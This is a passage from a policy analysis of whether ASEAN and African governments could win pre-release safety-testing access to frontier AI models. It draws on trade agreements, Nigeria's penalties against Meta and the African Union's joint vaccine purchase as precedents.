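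Deeper access is probably harder to win than a filter or a factory. A company can switch on a filter in one country without revealing its secrets, and it keeps any factory it builds under pressure. But if it gives a foreign agency an unreleased model that has no safeguards, the model could leak, and the company could not reverse that. The US government may also forbid the company from sharing the model. A telecoms regulator that is good at blocking websites may lack the secure computers and specialists needed for such testing.

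### ASEAN's record

ASEAN does not appear to have ever made a joint demand on a frontier developer, for access or anything else. Its 2024 guide to AI governance is voluntary. In October 2025 its leaders agreed to create an AI Safety Network, mainly to help members share expertise. That month the members also announced that they had largely finished negotiating the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a trade pact that covers areas such as data flows and digital payments. None of these initiatives involves negotiating with developers, though they may bring national rules closer together, which would make a joint demand easier to draft.

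The closest ASEAN countries have come to a common position towards AI companies is a declaration they adopted in Bali in October 2026. It is meant to protect journalism from unauthorised use by digital platforms and AI, according to Thailand Business News' *ASEAN Statement Calls on Nations to Safeguard Journalism Against Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But it is addressed to governments, and a company that ignored it would not lose its right to sell in the region.

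At the November 2026 summit in Manila, other countries came to ASEAN with proposals of their own:

- India joined ASEAN in promising ethical use of AI in disaster management, according to IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026).
- Japan announced a partnership on AI safety and security, according to *ASEAN* (2026), by Sputnik Việt Nam, a Russian state outlet.
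- Australia promoted its AI safety standards, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026).
- President Trump offered cooperation on "superintelligence", his administration's term for AI, according to The Star's *Trump offers to work with Asean on superintelligence* (2026).

The partnership with Japan is the most relevant to evaluators, because Japan has an AI safety institute that could help train them. But Japan would still need a developer's permission to share a model.

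ASEAN's structure makes it difficult for the bloc to threaten a developer with penalties. Its members normally decide by consensus, so any of the eleven (Timor-Leste joined in 2025) could block a joint demand. No ASEAN body can fine a company or ban its product, so each government would have to carry out the threat under its own laws.

The members also want different things from developers. Malaysia is trying to attract data centres, which bring investment and construction work, so it would not want to drive away the American companies that rent them. Indonesia, Vietnam and the Philippines have large populations, so they can threaten developers with a greater loss of future sales, but their governments also want cheap AI for small businesses and public services. Singapore has few consumers, and it has the most to lose from a dispute because it hosts developers' regional offices and already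 has its own memoranda with Anthropic and Microsoft. Poorer members such as Laos and Timor-Leste have little leverage and may care more about whether the models work in their languages.

Washington has been dealing with ASEAN's members separately. Stan (2026), in *'Whoever wins SI wins'*, reports that American companies are to supply government cloud systems to Malaysia and the Philippines, and that Brunei intends to build a data centre worth nearly $1 billion with American suppliers. Several of these deals are still only intentions. They resemble the side deals that could break up a bloc, because a government waiting for an American cloud contract has a reason to stay out of a campaign against American developers. They were not bribes for that purpose, since no bloc had formed.

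A few willing ASEAN members could act without a consensus. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines produce a little over half of ASEAN's output, and all three have shown that they will block an AI product. If they blocked Anthropic for three weeks, the company would lose about 0.08 percent of a year's revenue, compared with 0.38 percent from delaying a worldwide launch for four weeks in the earlier example. The three countries might therefore get to test a finished model, but to get a month of testing before launch, they would need to credibly threaten a much longer ban. That would be harder than it was with Grok, because businesses that had built their software on Claude would suffer more.

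Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027, but it has announced other priorities, including wider use of AI, shared tools for small firms and easier movement of data across borders (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). On testing, it is looking to the United Nations, where its foreign minister called in September for common rules and testing standards (CNA, 2026, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*). Phar and Li (2026) want the region itself to do more. In *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*, they argue that a crisis line between Washington and Beijing would not protect Southeast Asia from harm caused by frontier AI.

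### What the US trade agreements allow

Malaysia signed an agreement with the United States in October 2025 that would limit demands for access. Article 3.4 forbids Malaysia to require American companies to hand over or open up their technology, including "source code, or other proprietary knowledge", "as a condition for doing business in its territory" (American Presidency Project, *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade*, 2025).

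A Malaysian law that kept every new model off the market until officials had its weights would almost certainly break this rule. It is less clear whether a demand to test the model through an API would break it, since the company would keep the technology on its own servers but still give access to it. The Grok block is easier to defend, because Malaysia demanded safeguards and did not ask for xAI's technology.

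Two exceptions in the article could help an evaluator. A regulator may require source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if it protects the material from disclosure. Malaysia could therefore examine a system after an incident, although a developer might argue that the exception does not cover model weights. The article also exempts government purchasing, so Malaysia could make testing a condition of its own contracts, including the one for its planned government cloud, without depriving private users of anything.

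Other articles would also affect a regional demand for model access. Malaysia must consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests", and one requiring American developers to open their models might do so. Malaysia must also align with American export controls, so if Washington again barred foreigners from a model, Malaysia would be committed to supporting the order even though it excluded Malaysian evaluators.

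The agreement's legal status is unclear. It was to take effect 60 days after both sides confirmed completing their domestic procedures, but Malaysia never ratified it, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the agreement was based on. The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, then called the agreement "null and void". But the risk analysis firm RANE (2026) noted that March that neither government had given formal notice of termination.

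By November Johari was relying on the agreement again. The US Trade Representative had proposed extra tariffs of up to 18 percent on Malaysian goods, and said they could reach 25 percent if it was dissatisfied with the talks or Malaysia's commitments under the agreement. Johari replied that total tariffs should not exceed the 19 percent the two countries had agreed on, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). The United States will set the final rate in early 2027.

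Article 3.4 can therefore restrain Malaysia even if no court could enforce it. Malaysia exported about $52 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If the tariff covered all of them, raising it from 18 to 25 percent would add about $3.6 billion a year, several times what Anthropic earns in the whole of ASEAN. A Malaysian minister is unlikely to risk the higher rate for early access to a model.

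Other members are in similar talks. Cambodia signed a pact with the United States in 2025 and now faces a tariff of up to 18 percent, which could rise if negotiations go badly. Indonesia expects a rate in line with its own agreement, and Vietnam hopes for a deal in December, according to The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026). Thailand confirmed the terms of its agreement in the White House's *Joint Statement on an Agreement Between the United States of America* (2026), but the agreement may take months to come into effect. Each country has its own text and timetable, so the member with the strictest obligations would limit what they could all demand together.

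### Affordable supply and Chinese models

Many people in the region would say that testing frontier models is the wrong thing to bargain for. In *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy*, a 2026 article in The Straits Times, the political scientist Zenobia Chan argues that most governments and firms there need AI that is affordable, stays available and works in Thai, Khmer or Malay more than they need a slightly better benchmark score. Chan also warns that switching suppliers can become very expensive once an organisation has built its work around one, and expects governments to combine American and Chinese technology.

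After the US order of June 2026 shut off Anthropic's newest models, the computer scientist Roy Ka-Wei Lee made a similar case for Singapore. In The Straits Times' *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (2026), Lee recommends designing important services so that another model can take over, and supporting open models such as SEA-LION, which Singapore developed for the region's languages. Seen this way, threatening to exclude a model is an odd strategy, because a government that follows through causes the kind of interruption it fears.

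This argument is convincing for a clinic or a tax office. It is weaker for cybersecurity, because a bank in Jakarta may have to defend itself against attackers who use the best American model, whichever model the bank has chosen. Chan's concern about availability also applies to evaluators, because if export policy can delay a model for paying customers, it can delay one for a public testing agency too. A government with little money might still reasonably spend it on affordable models first, and rely on Britain or Japan to warn it about the most dangerous ones.

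Chinese open-weight models give the region an outside option. An evaluator can download one and test it in depth, as the EU's Joint Research Centre does, without permission from the developer or from Washington. It can repeat a test months later on the same version, and check how the model behaves in Indonesian or Vietnamese, which matters if local companies are using it. Testing these models is probably the cheapest way for a new team to acquire the skills that made Britain's AISI useful to developers.

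But the evaluator learns little about the strongest closed models. A good Chinese model can show roughly what attackers can do with software anyone can obtain, which is only a lower limit on what Mythos 5 can do. Published weights come without the developer's internal risk assessments and usually without its training data. The evaluator also gets the model at the same time as everyone else, so if it finds a serious danger, the developer can improve the next version but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

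Open models can still improve a government's bargaining position against an American developer. In the earlier Nash example, a threat of exclusion backfired when the product was worth 50 to its users. If they could get 40 of that from a Chinese model, they would lose only 10 from a ban, and the same threat would cut the bloc's payment for access from 16 to 6. Having a substitute helps most with everyday products. The Chinese model may be worth much less as a substitute for a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws.

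The Chinese option could help or hurt Southeast Asia in dealings with Washington. The US government wants the region to buy American AI, as its cloud deals show, so it may be more willing to please a region that could buy elsewhere. But it also worries about China obtaining American technology there. *ASEAN Philippines 2026* (Ariffin, 2026) reports that the day before Trump arrived in Manila, the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad. American officials may fear that a model could leak from a testing agency that works closely with Chinese developers. Before asking for an American model, such an agency would have to set up separate computers, and perhaps separate staff, for its Chinese and American work.

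## Africa: Nigeria's dispute with Meta and the joint vaccine purchase

The Southeast Asian governments blocked products until the companies made an acceptable offer. Nigeria instead fined Meta and left its services running, and Meta itself threatened to leave. The African Union, which has 55 member states, does not appear to have made a joint demand on any technology company, but in 2021 it negotiated a joint purchase of Covid-19 vaccines while richer governments were competing for the same doses.

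### Nigeria's three penalties

In May 2021 Nigeria's competition and consumer regulator, the FCCPC, began investigating a new WhatsApp privacy policy. Meta proposed remedies in April 2024, but the FCCPC found them inadequate, according to Article 19's *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024). The FCCPC fined Meta that July, and two other federal agencies then imposed their own penalties.

| Agency | Penalty | Date of order | Outcome by late 2026 |
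|---|---|---|---|
| FCCPC (competition and consumers) | $220 million | July 2024 | A tribunal upheld it, and Meta sought a settlement |
| ARCON (advertising) | 60 billion naira, about $37.5 million | 21 October 2024 | A court annulled it |
| NDPC (data protection) | $32.8 million | 18 February 2025 | The agency gave it up in a settlement |

The penalties total about $290 million, less than two days of Meta's net profit in 2024. News reports give different dates for them. BBC's *Meta threatens to cut off Facebook in Nigeria over huge fines* places all three in July 2024, while African Business' *Meta’s Nigerian future in doubt after $280m fines* (2025) places the largest in 2023. The dates in the table come from the agencies' orders and later court proceedings.

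On 25 April 2025 the Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal upheld the $220 million penalty and added $35,000 for the cost of the investigation. It struck down one of the regulator's orders because it had no legal basis, according to the FCCPC (2025).

Within about a week, news came out that Meta had warned in court papers that it might be "forced to effectively shut down the Facebook and Instagram services" in Nigeria. It did not mention WhatsApp. Meta objected most to a demand from the NDPC, the agency with the smallest fine, to approve any transfer of personal data out of the country in advance. Meta called this unrealistic. It runs its services from data centres abroad, so a refusal could have made Facebook unworkable in Nigeria, while a fine would only have made it less profitable.

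The regulator replied on 3 May that leaving would not cancel the penalty. The FCCPC also argued in *Quitting Nigeria Does Not Absolve Meta of Liability* (2025) that Meta had paid fines in the EU, Australia and elsewhere without threatening to leave. This is not quite right, because Meta blocked news in Australia in 2021 and told investors in 2022 that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe if it could not send data to the United States. The warnings in Europe and Nigeria were both about data transfers, on which the whole service depends.

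### Why neither side went through with it

According to African Business, more than 51 million Nigerians used Facebook, so the penalties came to about $5.70 per user. Meta earned roughly $50 per daily user worldwide in 2024 and certainly much less in Nigeria. If a Nigerian user brought in a tenth of the world average, the penalties would equal about 14 months of Nigerian revenue, or nearly three years of profit at Meta's usual margin. A company that expects to stay for decades would rather pay that than leave, and Meta might pay less by going to court. Rotimi Ogunyemi, a technology lawyer in Lagos, told African Business that the threat looked like "tactical pressure" and that Nigeria was Meta's largest African market.

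Meta also had to think about other governments. *Will Meta lawsuits shape Africa's data privacy laws?* (Jamiu, 2025) describes several African countries stepping up action against technology companies over privacy. Paying in full might have encouraged them, while leaving Nigeria would have shown them that Meta was serious, but the company would have lost its best market on the continent.

Nigeria threatened to enforce its orders, if necessary against the services themselves. The BBC reported that Meta had until the end of June 2025 to pay. The deadline passed without either side shutting the services down. Blocking Facebook would have hurt many Nigerian businesses at once. allAfrica's *The Bigger Picture Behind Meta's Threat to Shut Down Facebook, Instagram* cites a 2023 survey in which 56 percent of small firms said they sold only through such platforms. WhatsApp mattered even more. TechCabal's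 *Meta could take millions of SMEs with it if it exits Nigeria* (2025) puts its Nigerian users at 90 to 100 million, though African Business reports just over 50 million accounts.

The government had shown that it was willing to block a popular service when it suspended Twitter from June 2021 to January 2022, after the company deleted posts by President Muhammadu Buhari. Many Nigerians got around the ban, and ExpressVPN, which sells software for this purpose, reported an immediate 250 percent rise in Nigerian traffic. The government said it had reached a deal with Twitter but never published it, so outsiders cannot tell what the suspension achieved. Fewer small firms depended on Twitter than on Facebook or WhatsApp, so a developer or platform that knew this history would still have doubted that Nigeria would block Meta.

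American pressure also worked in Meta's favour. In February 2025 the White House told US agencies to prepare tariffs against countries whose rules burdened American companies. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already promised to work with President Trump against such governments.

### How much of the penalties survived

The NDPC gave way first. It signed a settlement with Meta on 30 October 2025, and a court adopted it four days later. The newspaper Premium Times obtained certified copies and described the terms in *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (allAfrica, 2026). The NDPC set aside all its orders, including the fine. Meta dropped its lawsuit, paid the agency's lawyers and promised its "best endeavours" to improve data protection. PPC Land's *Meta settles Nigerian privacy case for $32.8 million* reported that Meta had paid the fine, but it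 quotes the same clause setting aside the orders, so the Premium Times account is more likely to be correct.

Two of the demands that Nigeria gave up resemble what evaluators want from AI developers. The NDPC had ordered Meta to assess how its algorithms affected human rights and democracy in Nigeria, which would have required the company to study its own system and record the results. The settlement replaced this order with a general promise to follow the data protection act's rules on impact assessments. It also dropped the agency's demand that Meta give Nigerians opportunities similar to those of users in the larger markets of Europe and the United States.

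An NDPC spokesperson defended the deal as a way to correct breaches without harming business. The data protection lawyer Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse objected that Meta had promised little beyond what the law already required, and that its privacy notices in Nigeria were part of a global system shaped by European rules. In June 2026 the NDPC started a two-year programme of training and public education with Meta's support, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026). An agency may find it harder to start a new case against a company that funds one of its programmes.

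The advertising regulator, ARCON, lost in court on 18 June 2026 (Business Hallmark, *Court voids ARCON's N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria*). The judge found that ARCON had not heard the company's defence and could not impose a criminal fine without a conviction. *Court Declares ARCON's N60bn Fine Against Facebook Nigeria Illegal* (Soyele, 2026) reports that the judge also held that Facebook Nigeria was legally separate from its American parent, and that ARCON had not proved that the local company ran Facebook or Instagram. This last point could matter for AI because a developer's local office may employ only sales staff, and a regulator that fines it may find that the office has no control over the model.

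Afterwards a presidential aide, O'tega Ogra, publicly defended the judgment against the government's own regulator. Ogra is also vice president of an advertisers' association, and this double role drew criticism in allAfrica's *Presidential Aide's Defence of Facebook Judgment Sparks Debate* (2026). Nigeria's agencies had much the same trouble as the members of a bloc, because each had its own demands and lawyers and Meta could deal with them one at a time.

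In September 2026, only the $220 million penalty still stood, and Meta was negotiating a settlement with the FCCPC after losing its first appeal, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026). No outcome was public by early December.

Private users meanwhile won back part of what the NDPC had conceded. On 25 September 2026, a Lagos court found that Meta had profiled six applicants for advertising without a lawful basis and had sent their data abroad without authorisation. It awarded them $100,000 of the $200 million they sought (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). It also gave Meta eight weeks to show that its Nigerian operations complied with the data protection act. Meta can appeal.

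### What a smaller state could not have done

Nigeria's advantage was that Meta had a strong reason to stay in the country and contest the FCCPC's order. Any government can write such an order, and most can make telephone companies block a website. In a country with a tenth as many users, the same $290 million would have equalled more than 11 years of Meta's revenue there, on the assumption above, and Meta could have left or refused to pay. A smaller state could impose a smaller fine, but its regulator would still need lawyers who could oppose Meta's for several years.

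By the earlier GDP-based method, Nigeria supplies about 0.13 percent of Anthropic's sales, or about $100 million a year at October's rate, and perhaps $44 million in profit. If admitting an evaluator costs $5 million, the threat of a year's exclusion from Nigeria would be enough if Anthropic thought the chance of being excluded was above about 11 percent. A developer that looked at Meta's experience might well put the chance lower. More than two years after the first order, one of three penalties had survived, and there was no report that Meta had paid it. Leading AI models stay current for only months, so a developer could keep appealing a demand for access until the model was obsolete.

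### The African Union buys vaccines

In August 2020 the African Union set up a task team to obtain vaccines, according to *Between Ambitious Strategies and Reality*, a study of its Covid-19 strategy. A purchasing body, the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust (AVAT), followed in November. Strive Masiyiwa, a Zimbabwean businessman and the Union's special envoy, led the effort. The African Export-Import Bank (Afreximbank) advised on the finances, and UNECA, the UN's economic commission for Africa, gave technical support during the negotiations.

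By January 2021 the team had reportedly secured 270 million doses from Pfizer, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson. The firm contract it signed on 28 March was with Johnson & Johnson alone, for 220 million doses and an option on 180 million more. UNECA's *Africa announces the rollout of 400m vaccine doses* (2021) explains that the vaccine needed only one shot, which made it cheaper and easier to give. Most doses were to come from the company Aspen's plant in South Africa, according to AVATT's *Africa Signs Historic Agreement with Johnson & Johnson for 400 Million Doses* (2021).

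Money was the main obstacle to a deal. A manufacturer selling to 55 governments, some of them close to default, has to worry that several will not pay. Afreximbank took over that risk with a $2 billion guarantee and made a $330 million down payment in April, according to UNICEF UK's *AVAT to partner with UNICEF in scaling up vaccine deliveries*. The down payment was a fifth of the firm order's price. *Innovative health financing mechanisms*, a study of the purchase, describes how governments that could not pay on delivery could spread the cost over five years. They could also borrow from the World Bank.

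The members still had to order their shares, and many were slow to do so. Devex's *African Union struggles to garner interest in its J&J vaccines* reports that Benedict Oramah, Afreximbank's president, appealed to them as the September deadline for the option approached. Some governments may have been waiting for free doses from donors. The first six million doses went to 27 countries that had paid in full, while 18 others were still arranging World Bank loans, according to MyJoyOnline's *6 million Covid jabs to be delivered next week*.

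### Price and place in the queue

The EU had also bought from Johnson & Johnson, and both blocs agreed on a maximum of 400 million doses, so their contracts are easy to compare. The EU price below comes from a list that a Belgian minister posted online by mistake in December 2020. An Afreximbank official quoted in Peoples Gazette's *J&J COVID-19 vaccine cost Nigeria $7.50 per dose* (2021) gave the African price and contrasted it with a price of $10.

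| | European Union | African Union |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with Johnson & Johnson | October 2020 | March 2021 |
| Firm order | 200 million doses | 220 million doses |
| Option | 200 million doses | 180 million doses |
| Price per dose | $8.50 | $7.50 |
| First deliveries | April 2021 | August 2021 |

The African Union paid about 12 percent less and waited four months longer. Pooling may have helped lower the price, as Oramah argued. But Johnson & Johnson had promised to sell the vaccine without profit during the emergency, so it might have given a single African country much the same price.

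Early access matters more to an evaluator than price, because a model is most worth testing before release. The African Union's delay in getting vaccines came before it signed a contract. It took about seven months from setting up its task team to signing with Johnson & Johnson, while the European Commission took about two months from receiving its mandate to agreeing its first contract, with AstraZeneca. Part of the African Union's seven months went into building institutions and arranging finance that the EU already had. The EU had also begun paying deposits in 2020 for vaccines that might still have failed. After signing, the African Union waited between four and five months for its first doses, slightly less than the EU did. They arrived in the third quarter, as Johnson & Johnson (2021) had promised.

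An African evaluator would face a similar delay if governments waited until a dangerous model appeared to organise. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5. At that pace, a bloc that needed seven months to agree on a negotiator and a budget would miss two or three releases.

Signing early did not guarantee the EU timely delivery either. AstraZeneca delivered only about a quarter of the doses it had contracted to supply in the first three months of 2021. The Commission responded by restricting vaccine exports, which it could do because the factories were in the EU. South Africa had a factory too, but it had agreed in its contract with Johnson & Johnson not to restrict exports, and the company sent millions of doses from the Aspen plant to Europe that summer. European governments agreed to end the arrangement after protests in Africa. For frontier models, the country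 able to restrict exports is usually the United States, as its export order of June 2026 showed.

### More doses from COVAX

Gavi, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the vaccine coalition CEPI ran COVAX, a much larger pool for countries around the world. Donors paid for doses for 92 poorer countries. According to *The COVID-19 pandemic in the African continent*, COVAX doses had reached Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire by 1 March 2021. AVAT's first shipment came five months later.

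Two studies counted deliveries to the WHO's African region, which excludes Egypt and several other members of the African Union. *Progress with COVID-19 vaccination in the WHO African Region in 2021* found that AVAT had supplied 22.5 million doses by the end of 2021, or 7 percent of the total, compared with 200 million from COVAX. By the end of 2022, AVAT's total had risen to 72.2 million and COVAX's to 512 million, according to *COVID-19 Vaccination in the WHO African Region*. Even allowing for the excluded countries, AVAT delivered far less than its firm order of 220 million.

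COVAX brought more vaccine because richer countries paid for it or donated doses they didn't need, but its members had little say over when supplies came. It relied heavily on a manufacturer in India, and its larger pool of buyers could not prevent the Indian government from holding back exports in the spring of 2021. Deliveries to Africa then largely stopped. *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response* notes that low-income countries began vaccinating more than 100 days after high-income ones.

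African governments could end up in a similar position with AI testing if they rely on Britain, Japan or the EU to share their findings. This would cost African governments little and might give them more information than they could obtain themselves, but they would receive it after others had used it and might not receive all of it.

### What was not for sale

AVAT brought Johnson & Johnson a large order and a reliable payer for vaccines the company already wanted to sell, and the company gave up only doses it could have sold elsewhere. An evaluator brings a developer little or no revenue and asks for something the developer does not sell, such as a model without safeguards. A payment guarantee like Afreximbank's would not have persuaded Anthropic to admit ENISA, because the dispute was over security and American consent.

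Vaccine doses were also scarce in a way that AI models are not. A dose that went to Lagos could not go to Lisbon, but two evaluators can test the same model at once, although developers are short of engineers' time and computing capacity.

African governments asked vaccine makers for the knowledge of how to make the vaccines, which the companies were not selling. In October 2020 South Africa and India proposed that the World Trade Organization suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on Covid-19 products. More than 100 countries supported the idea. WTO members took until June 2022 to agree, and they adopted a much narrower measure that made it easier to override vaccine patents. The WHO also set up a centre in Cape Town to produce vaccines of the type made by Moderna and Pfizer. Neither company would share its methods, so the South African firm Afrigen copied Moderna's vaccine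 using public information.

This case is closer than the AVAT purchase to a demand for model weights or internal documents. The coalition included most of the world's population but obtained very little, partly because the companies feared losing control of their technology and several rich governments backed the companies. Afrigen's solution resembles testing an open-weight model, since the scientists learned a great deal but did not get access to what the leading company knew.

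The AVAT purchase is a useful precedent for things developers sell. The African Union could negotiate one contract for paid use of Claude or ChatGPT by its members' cybersecurity agencies, with a common price and a bank guarantee. Afreximbank's guarantee removed the risk that made small, poor countries unattractive customers. A shared laboratory with strong security could do the same for evaluators, since a developer would have to vet one facility instead of 55.

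### Rwanda, Kenya and AI developers

Rwanda has the broadest African agreement with a frontier developer. In February 2026 it signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic on health, education and public services. Government programmers get Claude and training, and teachers get 2,000 subscriptions. A month earlier, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced that they would spend $50 million on AI for African health clinics, starting in Rwanda.

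Rwanda produces about half a percent of Africa's output, so these organisations cannot have chosen it for its market. A small country whose government can quickly introduce a tool in every clinic or school may be a useful place to demonstrate it to larger customers. But as announced, neither agreement gives Rwanda early access to models for safety testing. The free subscriptions could also work like the side deals that can break up a bloc.

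Kenya takes part in testing AI models as the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. The network's joint tests have included Kiswahili, which Kenyan specialists are well placed to assess. Membership has given Kenya methods and contacts but no right to test a model before launch, because each member arranges its own access to unreleased models.

There is no record of a joint African demand for model access, so developers have not refused one. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and in April 2025 most of its members backed a declaration in Kigali that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI. Both documents concentrate on skills, data, computing and investment, which are reasonable priorities for governments whose citizens have little access to AI of any kind.

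### Regulators that already act together

The competition authority of COMESA, a trade bloc of 21 countries from Egypt to Eswatini, is the nearest thing to a joint African enforcer. It can investigate conduct that affects several members and fine a company up to 10 percent of its turnover in the bloc, without waiting for each government to act. It has fined the Confederation of African Football over the sale of broadcasting rights.

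COMESA's members produce a little over a third of Africa's output, so the earlier method puts Anthropic's annual sales there at about $430 million. A maximum fine would be around $43 million, well above the assumed $5 million cost of access. However, the authority lacks a suitable offence, because refusing to let an evaluator test a model does not normally break competition law. It could investigate whether a developer had misled customers about safety, ask for documents, and accept outside testing as part of a settlement. That would take a long time, and Nigeria's settlement with Meta shows how vague such commitments can become. Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies, are not members of COMESA.

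Other joint bodies are looser. Several national competition authorities, including those of Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, have a working group on digital markets, and data protection authorities have their own African network. Neither group can fine anyone, but each could draft one request for documents and have its members send it under their own laws. A developer would then have to prepare only one set of answers, and it could not tell each regulator that the others had asked for less.

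South Africa has shown that a national authority can win a substantial concession on its own. After its Competition Commission investigated digital platforms and the news media, Google agreed in 2025 to a support package for South African publishers worth 688 million rand, about $40 million. The Press Council of South Africa's *Big tech and big threats* argues that African media should pool resources to bargain with platforms. But access to AI models is harder to win than money, because Google could pay without showing South Africa how its systems work.

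### Is future demand worth anything now?

Those who want Africa to negotiate together often point to its growth, arguing that a developer that treats the continent badly now might lose hundreds of millions of future customers to a competitor. This is plausible because people build businesses and habits around one supplier, and Chinese companies already offer capable models that anyone can download. Microsoft estimated in early 2026 that Africans used the Chinese model DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of people elsewhere. American developers therefore have a reason to offer discounts, training and public partnerships, as Anthropic has done in Rwanda.

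Africa's market would have to grow very fast to change a developer's decision about one model. If Africa's share of Anthropic's revenue rose by 2 percent a year, it would take about 19 years to reach ASEAN's current level, and ASEAN has not obtained joint access with that share. AI use could grow much faster than the African economy, but a developer can wait to see whether it does before granting access.

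Suppliers also have a recent reason to be wary of promises about African demand. In 2022, Aspen obtained a licence to sell the Johnson & Johnson vaccine under its own name to African countries. African leaders had called for this kind of local production, but by then donated doses were plentiful, and the company received no orders.

Current revenue is a better argument than growth if the request is modest. At October's rate of sales, Anthropic makes roughly $500 million a year in profit across the African Union. A 1 percent chance of losing that for a year would outweigh the $5 million cost of admitting one evaluator to test a finished model. But the African Union cannot bar a product from its members' markets, so a developer may put the chance below 1 percent. Winning a four-week delay to a launch would require a 25 percent chance.
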